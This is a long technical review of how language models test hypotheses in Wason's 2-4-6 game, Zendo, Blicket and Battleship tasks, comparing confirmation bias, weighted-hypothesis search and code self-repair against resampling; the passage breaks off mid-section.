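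Wason's game is unusual because the typical guess, "increasing by two", is so much narrower than the rule, "increasing numbers". Of the million triples of numbers from 1 to 100, 161,700 are increasing and only 96 increase by two. The rule's breadth isn't the problem, since it covers only about a sixth of all triples. A random negative test refutes "increasing by two" about 16% of the time, and a positive test never does. An experimenter therefore has to know that the guesses were too narrow before calling a preference for positive tests a bias.

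### Language models in the number game

*WILT* (Banatt, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gave language models up to 30 tests and one final guess on each of 50 hidden rules about three numbers. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 14 rules. DeepSeek-v2.5 used about 27 tests per rule, and nearly ten of those repeated earlier ones. o1-preview hardly ever repeated a test, but it stopped after about eight and found 12 rules. Banatt and colleagues think gathering too little evidence hurt its results, which would make this a case of early commitment. They also saw behaviour like that of Wason's students. After finding that three equal numbers fit, a model would try more equal triples when it should have tested a broader rule such as x ≤ y ≤ z.

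Jhaveri and colleagues designed their version to record each guess along with the test that follows it. In each of a game's 45 rounds, the model states its current guess, proposes a triple and learns whether the triple fits the hidden rule. It never learns whether the guess was right. Each starting triple fits four of the rules in the test set. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3". With twenty starting triples and four possible rules for each, every model played 80 games. A game counts as a success if any of the 45 guesses matches the rule, even if the model later abandons that guess.

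To measure the preference for positive tests, they had a code-writing model translate each guess into a Python function and ran the function on the next triple. If it returned "true", the test was compatible with the guess, and otherwise it was incompatible. The measure is

I:C = total incompatible tests / total compatible tests,

added up over all 80 games, with each game counted only up to the first correct guess. A ratio of 0.25 means one negative test for every four positive ones. Wason averaged a separate ratio for each student and compared a triple with earlier reasons as well as the current one, so his figures and these aren't directly comparable.

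The study tested eight models but counts them as eleven, because it ran three Qwen3 models both with reasoning (their "thinking mode") and without it. With the plain instructions, all eleven ran more positive than negative tests, with negative-to-positive ratios from 0.14 to 0.72. Success rates ranged from 6% for the smallest Qwen3 model without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The models differed greatly in how often they recovered from a wrong first guess. GPT-4o's first guess, made before it ran any tests, was correct in nine of its 80 games. It did not find the rule within 45 rounds in any of the other 71. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first guess was correct in seven games, but by the end it had found the rule in 58.

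The Qwen3 models succeeded more often in thinking mode, even though they ran fewer negative tests. This suggests that positive testing is not the main obstacle.

| Model | Success without thinking | Success with thinking | I:C without thinking | I:C with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

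Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that the gains from thinking don't come from less confirmation bias. Thinking may instead have helped the models find better guesses for the same evidence. The ratios without thinking may also be misleadingly high, because the measure counts every triple that breaks the guessed rule, including those a model may propose by mistake when it answers without thinking.

### Two prompts from psychology

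Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed to help people with Wason's game. In Think-in-Opposites, the player picks one feature of the example and tests a triple with the opposite feature. If that triple also fits the rule, the feature is probably irrelevant. In Dual-Goal, the player has to find two rules, one for triples called DAX, which fit the original rule, and one for all other triples, which are called MED.

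The DAX and MED labels had already helped people in an earlier experiment. Klayman and Ha report that the participants ran fewer negative tests than usual, because they treated the two labels as separate hypotheses and ran positive tests of each.

The six models with reasoning raised their average success from 42% to 57% with the Dual-Goal prompt and to 55% with the Think-in-Opposites prompt. Their ratio of incompatible to compatible tests also rose. The five models without reasoning started at 19% success. Think-in-Opposites raised their success by about 6 percentage points and Dual-Goal lowered it by 6, and neither prompt changed their ratio significantly.

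The Dual-Goal prompt hurt Qwen3-32B without reasoning the most, lowering its success rate from 33% to 10%. All of its remaining successes were first guesses, so it never recovered from a wrong guess with this prompt. Models without reasoning wrote at most about two dozen tokens per turn in these games, which probably left them no room to work through a strategy before choosing a triple.

### Training models to choose better tests

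The prompt has to be included every time, so Jhaveri and colleagues also tried to train models to behave this way without it. They collected 72,000 test turns, including the reasoning, that Qwen3 models had produced with the Think-in-Opposites prompt. They then replaced that prompt with the plain instructions and fine-tuned models to produce the same turns. They trained the models only on choosing tests, not on guessing the rule, and used different rules from those in the final evaluation.

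Trained on its own turns, Qwen3-32B went from 41% to 64%, slightly more than it had achieved with the prompt itself. Qwen3-8B went from 21% to 35% with the same kind of training, which just missed statistical significance. The 8B model reached 59% when trained on the 32B model's turns instead, and 44% when the 32B model had produced those turns under the plain instructions. In the 44% case, its ratio didn't change significantly, so a good part of what the 8B model gained from the larger model's turns had little to do with negative tests.

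To see whether the training carried over to another game, they used the Blicket test, which psychologists designed to study how children learn about causes. Some objects are "blickets", and a machine turns on when the right number of them are on it. Depending on the hidden rule, that number is at least one, exactly one or all of them. The player tests objects on the machine and has to name both the blickets and the rule. Players bring strong expectations to this game. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), earlier work found that language-model agents reliably discover rules in which any one blicket is enough but fail when the machine needs several together. Adults have the same bias, while young children explore more evenly.

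Across 192 Blicket games, training on the number game raised the 32B model's score from 57% to 77%. Without special training, the same model scored 86% when given a version of the Think-in-Opposites prompt written for this game. Training the 8B model on its own turns raised its score only from 32% to 34%, and learning from the larger model didn't help it significantly here either.

The other transfer test used competition mathematics. The models attempted problems from AIME 2025, and after each wrong answer they were told it was wrong and tried again, up to five times, with all their earlier work in view. The trained 8B model eventually solved 60% of the problems, compared with 33% for the untrained one. On a second set, Beyond AIME, it solved 40% compared with 30%. Both differences are narrowly significant (p = 0.039 and p = 0.041). The 32B model rose from 73% to 80% on AIME 2025 and from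 52% to 54% on Beyond AIME, but neither gain is significant.

Jhaveri and colleagues take this as evidence that the training improves self-correction more generally, and suggest that the larger model had less room to improve. But the 8B model improved at mathematics and not at the Blicket test, while the 32B model did the reverse, which is odd if both learned the same general habit of questioning their hypotheses. The mathematics scores also count a problem as solved if any of six attempts was right. Without a comparison to six fresh attempts, we can't tell whether the trained 8B model made better use of being told it was wrong or just gave more varied answers.

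### Games in which the first guess is too narrow

Jhaveri and colleagues' test rules include narrow ones, such as "all cube numbers". A guess at such a rule can easily be too broad, in which case a positive test can refute it. Bertolazzi and colleagues designed their benchmark so that the first guess would usually be too narrow, as in Wason's game. Their hidden rules come from WordNet, a database that arranges words in categories and subcategories. Each rule is a broad category such as "animal", and the three starting examples all come from a narrower category inside it, such as "vertebrate". In each of up to 20 turns, the player either proposes three new items, with its current hypothesis and reasons, or submits a final guess. If the guess is wrong, the player is told so and the game continues. A second copy of the same model acts as the judge.

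In one game, GPT-5.2-Chat was given "thermoreceptor", "lateral line" and "third eye", and hypothesized that the rule was about sense organs. Several more sense organs fit, but its guess, "sensory organs or sensory receptors", was wrong. It then tried "heart, kidney, lung", which should not have fit under its hypothesis. They did fit, and its next guess, body parts, was correct.

Twelve models played 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat won 75%, GPT-OSS-120B 68% and GPT-5-Nano 12%. The best model without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, won 41%. Only 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without reasoning. So the preference for positive tests that Jhaveri and colleagues found in all their models isn't universal, although the games and instructions also differed between the studies.

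Models that ran more positive tests tended to win fewer games. The rank correlation across the twelve models was −0.78, where −1 would mean exactly reversed rankings. Bertolazzi and colleagues had GPT-5-Mini classify how the hypothesis related to the rule at every test. For almost all models, the hypothesis was too narrow in more than half of the tests, as intended.

With these labels they could calculate how often a test refuted the current hypothesis. This rate of conclusive falsification was 59% for GPT-OSS-20B, 53% for GPT-OSS-120B, 50% for GPT-5.2-Chat, 27% for GPT-5-Nano and 18% for Llama-4-Maverick. Its correlation with the share of positive tests was −0.94, which mostly confirms that the design worked, because only a negative test can refute a hypothesis that is too narrow. A higher rate did not always mean more wins, since GPT-5.2-Chat won the most games with a lower rate than either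 GPT-OSS model.

### Losing by wandering

A game that GPT-5.2-Chat lost shows what else can go wrong. The rule was "artifact", meaning a man-made object, and the examples were "relay", "primary coil" and "solenoid". The model started well by testing components without coils and then mechanical parts, broadening its hypothesis each time the test fit. After "tangible physical objects" was wrong, it tested whether the words had two syllables. Later it found that "rock, tree, river" did not fit and guessed "man-made components of engineered systems".

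This guess was wrong only because it was too narrow, but the model gave up the correct part along with the rest. After learning that "chair, car, computer" fit, it guessed that the rule was words containing the letter "o", which two of those three words don't contain. It then guessed "non-living things" and "countable nouns", and ran out of turns while testing for the letter "e". Nine of its fourteen tests were negative. The model dropped its hypotheses and had the evidence it needed, but it never proposed the simple category that fit all of it.

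The other lost games suggest that this wandering was common. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that lost games had more hypotheses that partly overlapped with the rule, neither too narrow nor too broad. For GPT-5.2-Chat, the share of turns with such hypotheses was 27 percentage points higher in lost games than in won ones. In 92% of its lost games, it also proposed at least one rule about letters, syllables or other surface features of the words. That figure is high partly because its lost games usually ran to twenty turns, while its won games averaged fewer than six, so it had far more chances to propose such a rule when it lost. Some of the stronger models reached the correct rule and then either abandoned it or never submitted it.

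### Whether positive testing causes failure

The correlation across models can't settle this, because a more capable model may both choose better tests and draw better conclusions from them. Comparing games played by the same model removes that problem. Of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, 20% were positive in the games it won and 50% in the games it lost. Bertolazzi and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all 1,200 games, accounting for differences in ability between the language models. For a typical language model, it predicts a success rate of about 88% if no tests are positive and about 10% if all are.

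Their analysis doesn't account for differences between the games, some of which were much harder than others. Games with the rule "artifact" had both the lowest success rates and the highest shares of positive tests, while GPT-5.2-Chat won every "animal" game. A hard rule could make a model both lose and run more positive tests. The pattern is also less consistent in the number game. With the plain instructions, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B in thinking mode had slightly lower ratios of incompatible to compatible tests in the games they solved than in those they didn't.

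The prompts provide better evidence, since the same models played the same games and only the instructions changed. The instructions clearly made the models with reasoning succeed more often, but it is less clear that they did so by producing more negative tests. They also made some models reason at greater length. Qwen3-8B, for example, went from about 1,090 tokens per turn to 1,720 with Think-in-Opposites and 2,140 with Dual-Goal. Looking for the opposite of a feature may also bring new rules to mind, apart from any effect on the test.

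Success and the ratio did not always change together. Think-in-Opposites raised the success of QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, from 50% to 59%, while its ratio stayed at about 0.37. With Dual-Goal, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 14 of 15 games with rules about positive and negative numbers, up from 6, while its ratio hardly changed. On rules about odd and even numbers, it solved 8 of 15, down from 13, while its ratio rose from 0.75 to 0.88. The samples are small, but the results don't fit a simple account in which more negative tests lead to more success.

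Banatt and colleagues more directly separated a model's choice of tests from the conclusions it draws, by giving models test cases that a different model had chosen. They found that some models are better at choosing tests and others at working out the rule from the results, and that combining two models might work better than using one strong model.

Jhaveri and colleagues separated choosing tests from thinking of rules in another way. They gave three Qwen3 models a list of candidate rules and told them that all were equally likely. With just four tests and five guesses, the models found the correct rule in 69% to 79% of games, compared with 21% to 41% in the full game. Part of that is luck, since five different random guesses from a list of twelve rules would include the right one 42% of the time. A higher ratio still went with more success (a rank correlation of 0.34), so the choice of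 tests seems to matter even when the candidates are known. But Think-in-Opposites roughly doubled the ratio of the two larger models and barely changed their success. The 14B model stayed at 79% and the 32B model rose from 77% to 79%, while the 8B model improved more, from 69% to 78%. Jhaveri and colleagues think the shorter game was too easy for the prompt to make a large difference. Another explanation that fits the results is that much of the prompt's benefit in the full game comes from helping models think of the right rule.

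## Keeping several weighted hypotheses instead of one

A model that keeps only one candidate rule can't work out which test would be most informative, because that depends on which rival rules the test would tell apart. One remedy is to have the language model only propose and revise rules, while an ordinary program keeps track of many at once. The program weights each rule by how probable it is and uses the weights to choose the next test.

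Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning*, adapted a statistical method called sequential Monte Carlo, which approximates a probability distribution with a limited set of samples and updates them as data arrive. In their version each sample is a rule written in English:

1. The model reads the first example and proposes a list of rules.
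2. The program weights each rule by how well it predicts the examples so far. To check this, a second model translates the rule into code.
3. The program draws a new set of rules at random from the old set, each with a chance equal to its weight. Rules with high weights get copied and rules with low weights tend to disappear.
4. The model suggests several tests, and the program runs the one with the highest expected information gain.
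5. The program picks the rules that now fit worst and asks the model for variants of them, for example with a different colour or an extra condition. It leaves the others alone and returns to step 2.

The weights follow Bayes' rule. If x₁ to x_t are the tests so far and y₁ to y_t their outcomes, the weight of a rule h is

w(h) ∝ p(h) × p(y₁ | x₁, h) × … × p(y_t | x_t, h),

scaled so that all the weights add up to 1. The prior p(h) favours rules with fewer words. The full algorithm also divides by the probability that the model proposes h, since otherwise a rule would gain weight just because the model suggests it often.

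The uncertainty in a set of weights is H(w) = −Σ w(h) log₂ w(h), measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The expected information gain of a test x is the current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty after the answer:

EIG(x) = H(w) − Σ P(y | x) × H(w after answer y).

The sum runs over the possible answers, and P(y | x) is the total weight of the rules that predict answer y. If every rule makes a definite prediction, the formula reduces to the uncertainty about the answer. For a yes-or-no test with probability P of a yes, that is −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P). Such a test gives no information if all the rules agree and one bit if the weight is split evenly between yes and no.

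### A worked example with 2-4-6

Suppose a model has proposed three rules that fit the triple 2, 4, 6. The table shows each rule's weight and its predictions for three possible tests.

| Rule | Weight | 8, 10, 12 | 3, 5, 7 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers rising by two | 0.90 | yes | no | no |
| Rising by two | 0.08 | yes | yes | no |
| Increasing | 0.02 | yes | yes | yes |
| Probability of a yes | | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
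| Expected information gain (bits) | | 0 | 0.47 | 0.14 |

The program chooses 3, 5, 7, a negative test of the leading rule, without being told to look for disconfirming evidence. If the answer is yes, the weight on "even numbers rising by two" drops to zero. The other two rules keep their 4:1 ratio, so "rising by two" gets 0.80 and "increasing" gets 0.20. Testing 1, 2, 3 would then give an expected 0.72 bits of information, because the two remaining rules disagree about it.

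Overconfidence in the leading rule makes every useful test look less informative than it is. If the evidence justified weights of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, testing 3, 5, 7 would be worth 1 bit and testing 1, 2, 3 would be worth 0.47 bits. If a program instead gave the leading rule a weight of 0.90 and split the rest in the same 4:1 ratio, the tests would appear to be worth only 0.47 and 0.14 bits. At 0.99, they would appear to be worth 0.08 and 0.02 bits. The order of the tests stays the same here, but a program that stops when no test seems worth running will stop too early.

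Unreliable answers also reduce the value of a test. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, give the formula for answers that are wrong with probability ε. If H(P) now stands for the uncertainty about a yes-or-no answer, the gain is

H(ε + (1 − 2ε)P) − H(ε).

If a tenth of answers are wrong, testing 3, 5, 7 gives an expected 0.21 bits of information instead of 0.47. A yes then lowers the probability of "even numbers rising by two" only to 0.50, with 0.40 for "rising by two" and 0.10 for "increasing". *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (2026) also allows for misleading results, in a task with keys and boxes where a key may fail because the lock is stiff.

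### Zendo with and without the outside program

Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues tested their method on Zendo, a game in which the player builds scenes from coloured blocks and learns whether each one fits a hidden rule, such as "all are the same size". Each player saw one scene that fit, built seven more as tests, and then judged eight new scenes. Half of the new scenes fit, so random guessing would get four right on average. GPT-4 Turbo proposed possible rules from text descriptions of the scenes, and the human scores came from an earlier study of 30 people.

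| Player or method | Average score out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 4.60 |
| People | 5.26 |
| New rules from scratch each round, weighted | 6.01 |
| New rules each round, with refinement of the best one | 6.18 |
| Weighted rules carried forward and revised | 6.55 |

Most of the improvement over the model alone came from proposing many new rules each round, checking them with code and taking a weighted vote among them. This scored 6.01 without carrying any rules forward. Carrying rules forward added about half a point when each method made five model calls per round, but with one call per round, all three methods scored about 6.15.

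In a second game, based on the Blicket test, the full method solved seven of 20 tasks perfectly, refining the best rule solved three, and the model alone solved none. These samples are small, but the ranking is the same as in Zendo.

The model was much better at proposing rules than at choosing tests. When it was given the current rules and chose the test itself, the score fell from 6.55 to 4.72, below the 5.84 from random tests. When the program selected the best of ten candidate tests, it made no difference whether the model or a random generator had suggested them.

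Models can also have trouble using weights calculated for them. In *RLIE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote rules for classifying texts, and the researchers used logistic regression to fit a weight for each rule. Adding up the weighted rules correctly classified 70.9% of reviews as genuine or fake. When DeepSeek received the same rules and weights in a prompt and classified the reviews itself, it got 65.4% right, about the same as with the rules alone. The weighted sum also did better than DeepSeek with the rules and weights on the other five tasks.

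The revisions are small. In one Zendo game, the program kept the short rule "There must be a blue block" until a scene with a blue block touching a green one turned out not to fit the game's hidden rule. The model then changed its rule to "there must be a blue block touching a red block". The prompt asks for this kind of local change, so each rule develops much as it does when a model revises its only guess, but other rules remain available if the revised one fails. Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues compare their method to "normal science", in which scientists make piecemeal changes within an existing framework, and say that it does not model the deeper changes that come from reanalysing all the past data.

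### Anchoring in a small set of rules

Exact Bayesian updating gives the same result whatever order the evidence arrives in, because the formula multiplies the same numbers. A program that keeps only a limited number of rules loses this property. It may drop a rule early, and later evidence can't raise that rule's weight unless the model proposes the rule again.

Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, used this limitation to model how people learn. Each hypothesis in their system consists of an English description and a Python program that makes the predictions. Shorter descriptions get a higher prior. They used GPT-4 rather than a reasoning model because the method needs many plausible hypotheses, and developers train reasoning models to produce one best answer.

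In one task, taken from an earlier experiment, people saw examples from an unknown set of numbers. Those who saw 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36, 39, in that order, tended to settle on numbers around 30, even though most of the later numbers are multiples of three. When 31 came near the end (30, 33, 24, 21, 36, 31, 39), people settled on multiples of three and ignored the 31. The system reproduced both patterns. Giving people a memory task at the same time strengthened their anchoring on early numbers, and reducing the system's set from 70 rules to 20 had the same effect. Keeping several hypotheses therefore does not remove anchoring, though a larger set weakens it.

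The system also predicted which of 250 list functions people find difficult. With a budget of five proposals, it matched people's accuracy better than an earlier purpose-built search that tried up to 500,000 programs for each new example. Processing all the examples at once made the match worse. Resembling people is a different goal from finding the most rules. In the 2024 Zendo study, rules that allowed for exceptions scored 5.35, lower than strict rules, but came much closer to people's average score and pattern of errors.

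### Reconstructing programs

In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, Robin Chan and Ryan Cotterell applied the approach to the hidden Python functions of CodeARC. A model writes 64 candidate programs, and the prior for each program is the probability that the model assigns to it. The algorithm groups programs that give identical outputs on 64 sample inputs. It then queries the hidden function on the input with the highest expected information gain and discards the programs that predicted the wrong output. If too few remain, it prompts the model for new ones. It stops when one group holds more than half of the weight.

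They compared this with CodeARC's own agent, in which the model chooses the inputs and decides when to submit. They also ran a control that returned a program from the heaviest group among the 64 initial programs, without making any queries. The table shows the percentage of functions each method solved when it started with one example.

| Model | Agent alone | Heaviest group, no queries | Full method |
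|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 13.4 | 14.6 | 16.7 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 13.0 | 17.9 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.9 | 16.8 | 23.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.0 | 21.7 | 33.5 |
| Olmo3-7B | 6.3 | 15.9 | 24.1 |
| Ministral-8B | 23.9 | 13.6 | 17.1 |

The control separates the effect of sampling many programs from the effect of making queries. For Olmo3-7B, more than half of the gain came from writing many programs and choosing the most heavily weighted behaviour. For Qwen2.5-32B, that step alone was worse than the agent, so the gain depended on the queries. Without queries, the model reached only 22.4%, even when it sampled 112 programs, about as many as the full method uses. Ministral-8B did better on its own, whether it started with one example or ten.

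Choosing the most informative query mattered less here than in Zendo. The queries with the highest expected information gain guaranteed about twice as much information as random ones and saved about one example per run, but accuracy differed by at most six percentage points among the four methods of choosing queries. Chan and Cotterell explain that success depends mainly on whether the model has written a correct program. If it has, any of the four methods will find it within a few steps.

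All six models were also badly overconfident, with the heaviest initial group correct far less often than its weight implied. This is hard to repair later, because an answer that two programs both predict leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged, just as "rising by two" and "increasing" kept their 4:1 ratio in the example. A wrong program that starts with more weight than the right one therefore stays ahead unless a query contradicts it, and the algorithm often stops before that happens. Runs that returned a program had used fewer than three examples on average, and 34% to 63% of all runs, depending on the model, ended with a wrong program. In the 2-4-6 example, the same stopping rule would submit "even numbers rising by two" before running any tests.

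### Rules that never make the list

An improbable rule can recover surprisingly quickly if it is on the list. Let p be the initial weight of the correct group of programs, and suppose that every answer is guaranteed to provide at least γ bits. If p is at most one half, Chan and Cotterell prove that the search ends after at most

⌊(1/γ) × log₂(1/(2p))⌋ + 1

queries, where the brackets mean rounding down. With γ = 1, a starting weight of 0.02 gives at most five queries and a weight of 0.0001 gives at most thirteen. But a rule that the model never proposes has a weight of zero, and no number of queries can raise it. In 13% to 49% of the CodeARC runs, none of the sampled programs was consistent with the answers.

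Grand and colleagues show how well the method can work without this problem. In their version of the game Battleship, the hypotheses are possible arrangements of ships, which an ordinary program can generate. The player can ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions and fire up to 40 shots. On its own, Llama-4-Scout, a comparatively weak model, scored 0.367 on a 0-to-1 measure of targeting accuracy. When the program used weighted arrangements to choose among the model's questions, select the shots and decide when to ask, the score rose to 0.764, and Llama-4-Scout beat people in 82% of simulated match-ups. Better questions alone added only about 0.02, because most of the gain required the program to work out what the answers implied for the next shot.

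The results were much worse in *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026), where a language model has to propose the rules. This benchmark uses pictures of three-dimensional scenes and 22 hidden rules, and a player wins only by stating the exact rule. GPT-5-mini won 44.5% of games on its own and 13.6% with a version of the 2024 method. When text descriptions replaced the pictures, it won 57.6% alone and 24.2% with the method, so poor vision doesn't explain the difference. On a subset of six rules, people won 73.3% of games and GPT-5-mini alone won 40%.

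Yet GPT-5-mini with the weighted rules was the best of the automated players at predicting whether a scene would fit, with 75.2% correct compared with 56.7% for the model alone. It still won only on the simplest class of rules. Partly correct rules can together give good predictions even when none of them is the true rule. The Zendo score in the 2024 study also measured predictions, which may partly explain why the method looked so much better there. After about ten examples, the method's tests in *ZendoWorld* provided almost no information, less than randomly built scenes did. Expected information gain only measures how well a test separates the rules on the list, so if they are all wrong in similar ways, the calculation can rate useless tests highly.

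Samples from one model often resemble each other, so asking for more proposals does not guarantee variety. When Yang and colleagues ran single-rule refinement on a task about news headlines, all five rules it kept concerned aggressive imagery. Copying rules in proportion to their weights can narrow the set further. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) describes this problem, known as sample impoverishment, as common in such methods. If a program draws ten rules using the original weights from the 2-4-6 example, there is an 82% chance that "increasing" disappears and a 35% chance that all ten are "even numbers rising by two". In the latter case, every possible test then appears to provide zero bits of information.

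The method also needs many model calls. On CodeARC it used 32 to 78 calls per function, while the agent used 5 to 10. In *ZendoWorld* it used 115 million tokens for 110 games, compared with 23 million for the model alone. More proposals help in some settings. Accuracy on CodeARC was still rising at 256 programs, but scores in the 2024 Zendo study levelled off at five calls per round.

A strong model may not need this help. In Battleship, GPT-5 scored 0.716 alone and did not improve significantly when the program chose its questions or shots. Grand and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 may already use similar strategies internally. With the full method, which calls the model many times, Llama-4-Scout still beat GPT-5 in 67% of match-ups at about 1% of the cost.

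## Repairing failed code compared with starting again

Weighted search keeps many candidate programs at once, but coding tools usually work on one at a time. The model writes a program, the tool runs it against tests, and if a test fails, the model gets the program back with the test output and a request to fix it. Researchers call this self-repair. It is the most familiar form of refinement, and it is easy to compare with resampling because both can be scored on the same tests.

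### Early evidence from Codex and GPT-4

Code in a prompt can influence a model's answer even if the model didn't write it. Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, tested this on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, using the 164 short Python problems of the HumanEval benchmark. They inserted an "anchor function" before each problem. It began with the first lines of a correct solution, but then looped over the inputs and printed them. Codex then had to complete a solution to the real problem, which started with the same correct lines.

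The anchor functions lowered Codex's accuracy. When the prompt included at least one line of the correct solution, the loop from the anchor function appeared in 32% to 61% of Codex's answers, and the print statement in 26% to 44%. Many of these answers combined the anchor lines with other code rather than copying the whole function. But the prompt didn't include any warning that the function was wrong, so Codex had some reason to use it as a guide. That reason doesn't apply to self-repair, where the model is told that the program failed.

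In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) compared self-repair with writing the same total number of programs from scratch. If a model wrote n programs and then m repairs of each, they compared the result with n + nm fresh programs. They tested GPT-4 on 300 problems from APPS, a benchmark that ranges from introductory exercises to competition problems. With ten first programs and one repair of each, GPT-4's success rate was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs. With two first programs and ten repairs of each, it was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh programs. GPT-4 therefore did better with many different first programs than with many repairs of the same few.

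In this version of self-repair, the model explains what went wrong before it rewrites the program. Olausson and colleagues suspected that poor explanations limited repair, so they tested better ones. When a stronger model wrote the explanations for Code Llama or GPT-3.5, repair outperformed fresh attempts at every budget. For GPT-4, they recruited 16 programmers to explain 40 of its failed programs. The share of repairs that passed all tests rose from 33.3% with GPT-4's own explanations to 52.6% with the programmers' explanations, and on competition problems it rose from 3.7% to 14.7%. These are success rates per repair of the same programs, so extra attempts can't explain the gains.

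GPT-4's explanations were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the programmers. GPT-4 also suggested small changes more often than the programmers did, and large changes, such as switching to a different algorithm, slightly less often. So some of its failed repairs came from misdiagnosis, which would be a problem even for a model with no tendency to copy.

### Four kinds of retry

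To measure the effect of the failed program separately from that of the test output, Verma borrowed the idea of a placebo from medicine. The models were three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the benchmark was MBPP+, a set of 378 short Python tasks. Each model first wrote one program per task, always choosing the most probable token. If that program failed, the model had up to eight retries in one of four conditions:

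- Resample: the model sees only the original task.
- Placebo: it also sees its failed program and a notice that the program was incorrect.
- Feedback: it sees the failed program with the failing input, the expected output and the actual output.
- Reflect: it sees the same as in the feedback condition, and has to explain the failure in words before rewriting the program.

All retries were random draws with the same settings. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by the end.

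| Model size | No retry | Resample | Placebo | Feedback | Reflect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3B | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7B | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

In the first row, feedback did 12.2 points better than no retry and 6.1 points worse than resampling, the two comparisons described at the start of this reference.

The placebo condition isolates the effect of the failed program. Including the program lowered the score by 6.1 points at 1.5B and 6.9 points at 3B, both statistically significant, while the difference at 7B was small and not significant. The gains from adding the real test output to the placebo were 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points at the three sizes, none significant. This is surprising because the output included the correct answer for an input that also counted towards the score.

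Verma attributes the loss to anchoring. When the prompt included a failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% under resampling. "Nearly identical" means a similarity above 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it could include a few real repairs, such as changing "<" to "<=". The longer prompt probably isn't the cause, because adding two solved examples from other tasks to the prompt for the first attempt didn't change the scores significantly.

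### What copying costs

If a fresh attempt at a task has a 0.2 chance of success, the chance that at least one of eight fresh attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 0.83. If four of the eight are copies of a program that has already failed, only the other four can succeed, and the chance drops to 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 0.59.

The actual loss was smaller. Of the tasks that the 1.5B model failed at first, it eventually solved about 42% by resampling and 28% in the placebo condition. Many of the other tasks were probably too hard for it in any condition, so copying did not reduce its success on them.

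Asking for an explanation first reduced near-identical retries by about a third. At 3B and 7B, this condition also scored highest of the three in which the model saw its failed program, as the anchoring account predicts. The 1.5B model copied less in this condition but solved exactly as many tasks as in the other two, so making the new program more different doesn't necessarily make it correct. The 1.5B model also wrote about 345,000 tokens in this condition, compared with 63,000 when resampling.

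### Why the penalty shrinks for better models

Verma repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder, a model family from a different company. Showing the model its failed program lowered performance by 13.8 points at 1.3 billion parameters and by 4.5 points at 6.7 billion. The penalty also remained, at 7.9 points, when the 1.5B Qwen model ran at full numerical precision. Across the six configurations, the penalty was smaller when more first attempts succeeded, with a correlation of 0.96. The proposed explanation is that a better model's failed program is closer to being right, so staying near it does less harm.

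Part of that correlation follows from arithmetic. All conditions start from the same first attempts, so they can differ only on tasks where the first attempt failed, and weaker models fail more of them. Dividing the penalty by the share of failed first attempts removes this effect.

| Model | First attempts that succeeded | Penalty in points | Penalty per 100 failed first attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
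| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 20.1% | 13.8 | 17 |
| Qwen 1.5B, full precision | 56.1% | 7.9 | 18 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 56.6% | 6.1 | 14 |
| Qwen 3B | 59.8% | 6.9 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 60.8% | 4.5 | 11 |
| Qwen 7B | 70.9% | 1.9 | 7 |

The two largest models still have the smallest penalties. Among the other four, models with better first attempts no longer have smaller penalties, and the weakest model doesn't stand out. The evidence for a trend therefore comes mostly from the two largest models.

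All of these models are small, the tasks are single short functions, and the main results come from one family of benchmarks. The model also never received the test output without its failed program, so the experiment can't show whether the output would have helped if there had been no failed program to copy.

### The failed text and the error message

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured the effects of the failed text and the error message separately. The study used six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, which had to call software tools in a simulated office, for example to look up a contact. Let C be the conversation before an attempt, a the call that fails and o the error message. The change in the log-probability of writing the same call again is

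log P(a | C, a, o) − log P(a | C).

A useful error message should make this negative. To find out where the change comes from, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral message n, which acknowledged the call without revealing whether it had worked. The change then splits into two parts:

- effect of the text: log P(a | C, a, n) − log P(a | C)
- effect of the error message: log P(a | C, a, o) − log P(a | C, a, n)

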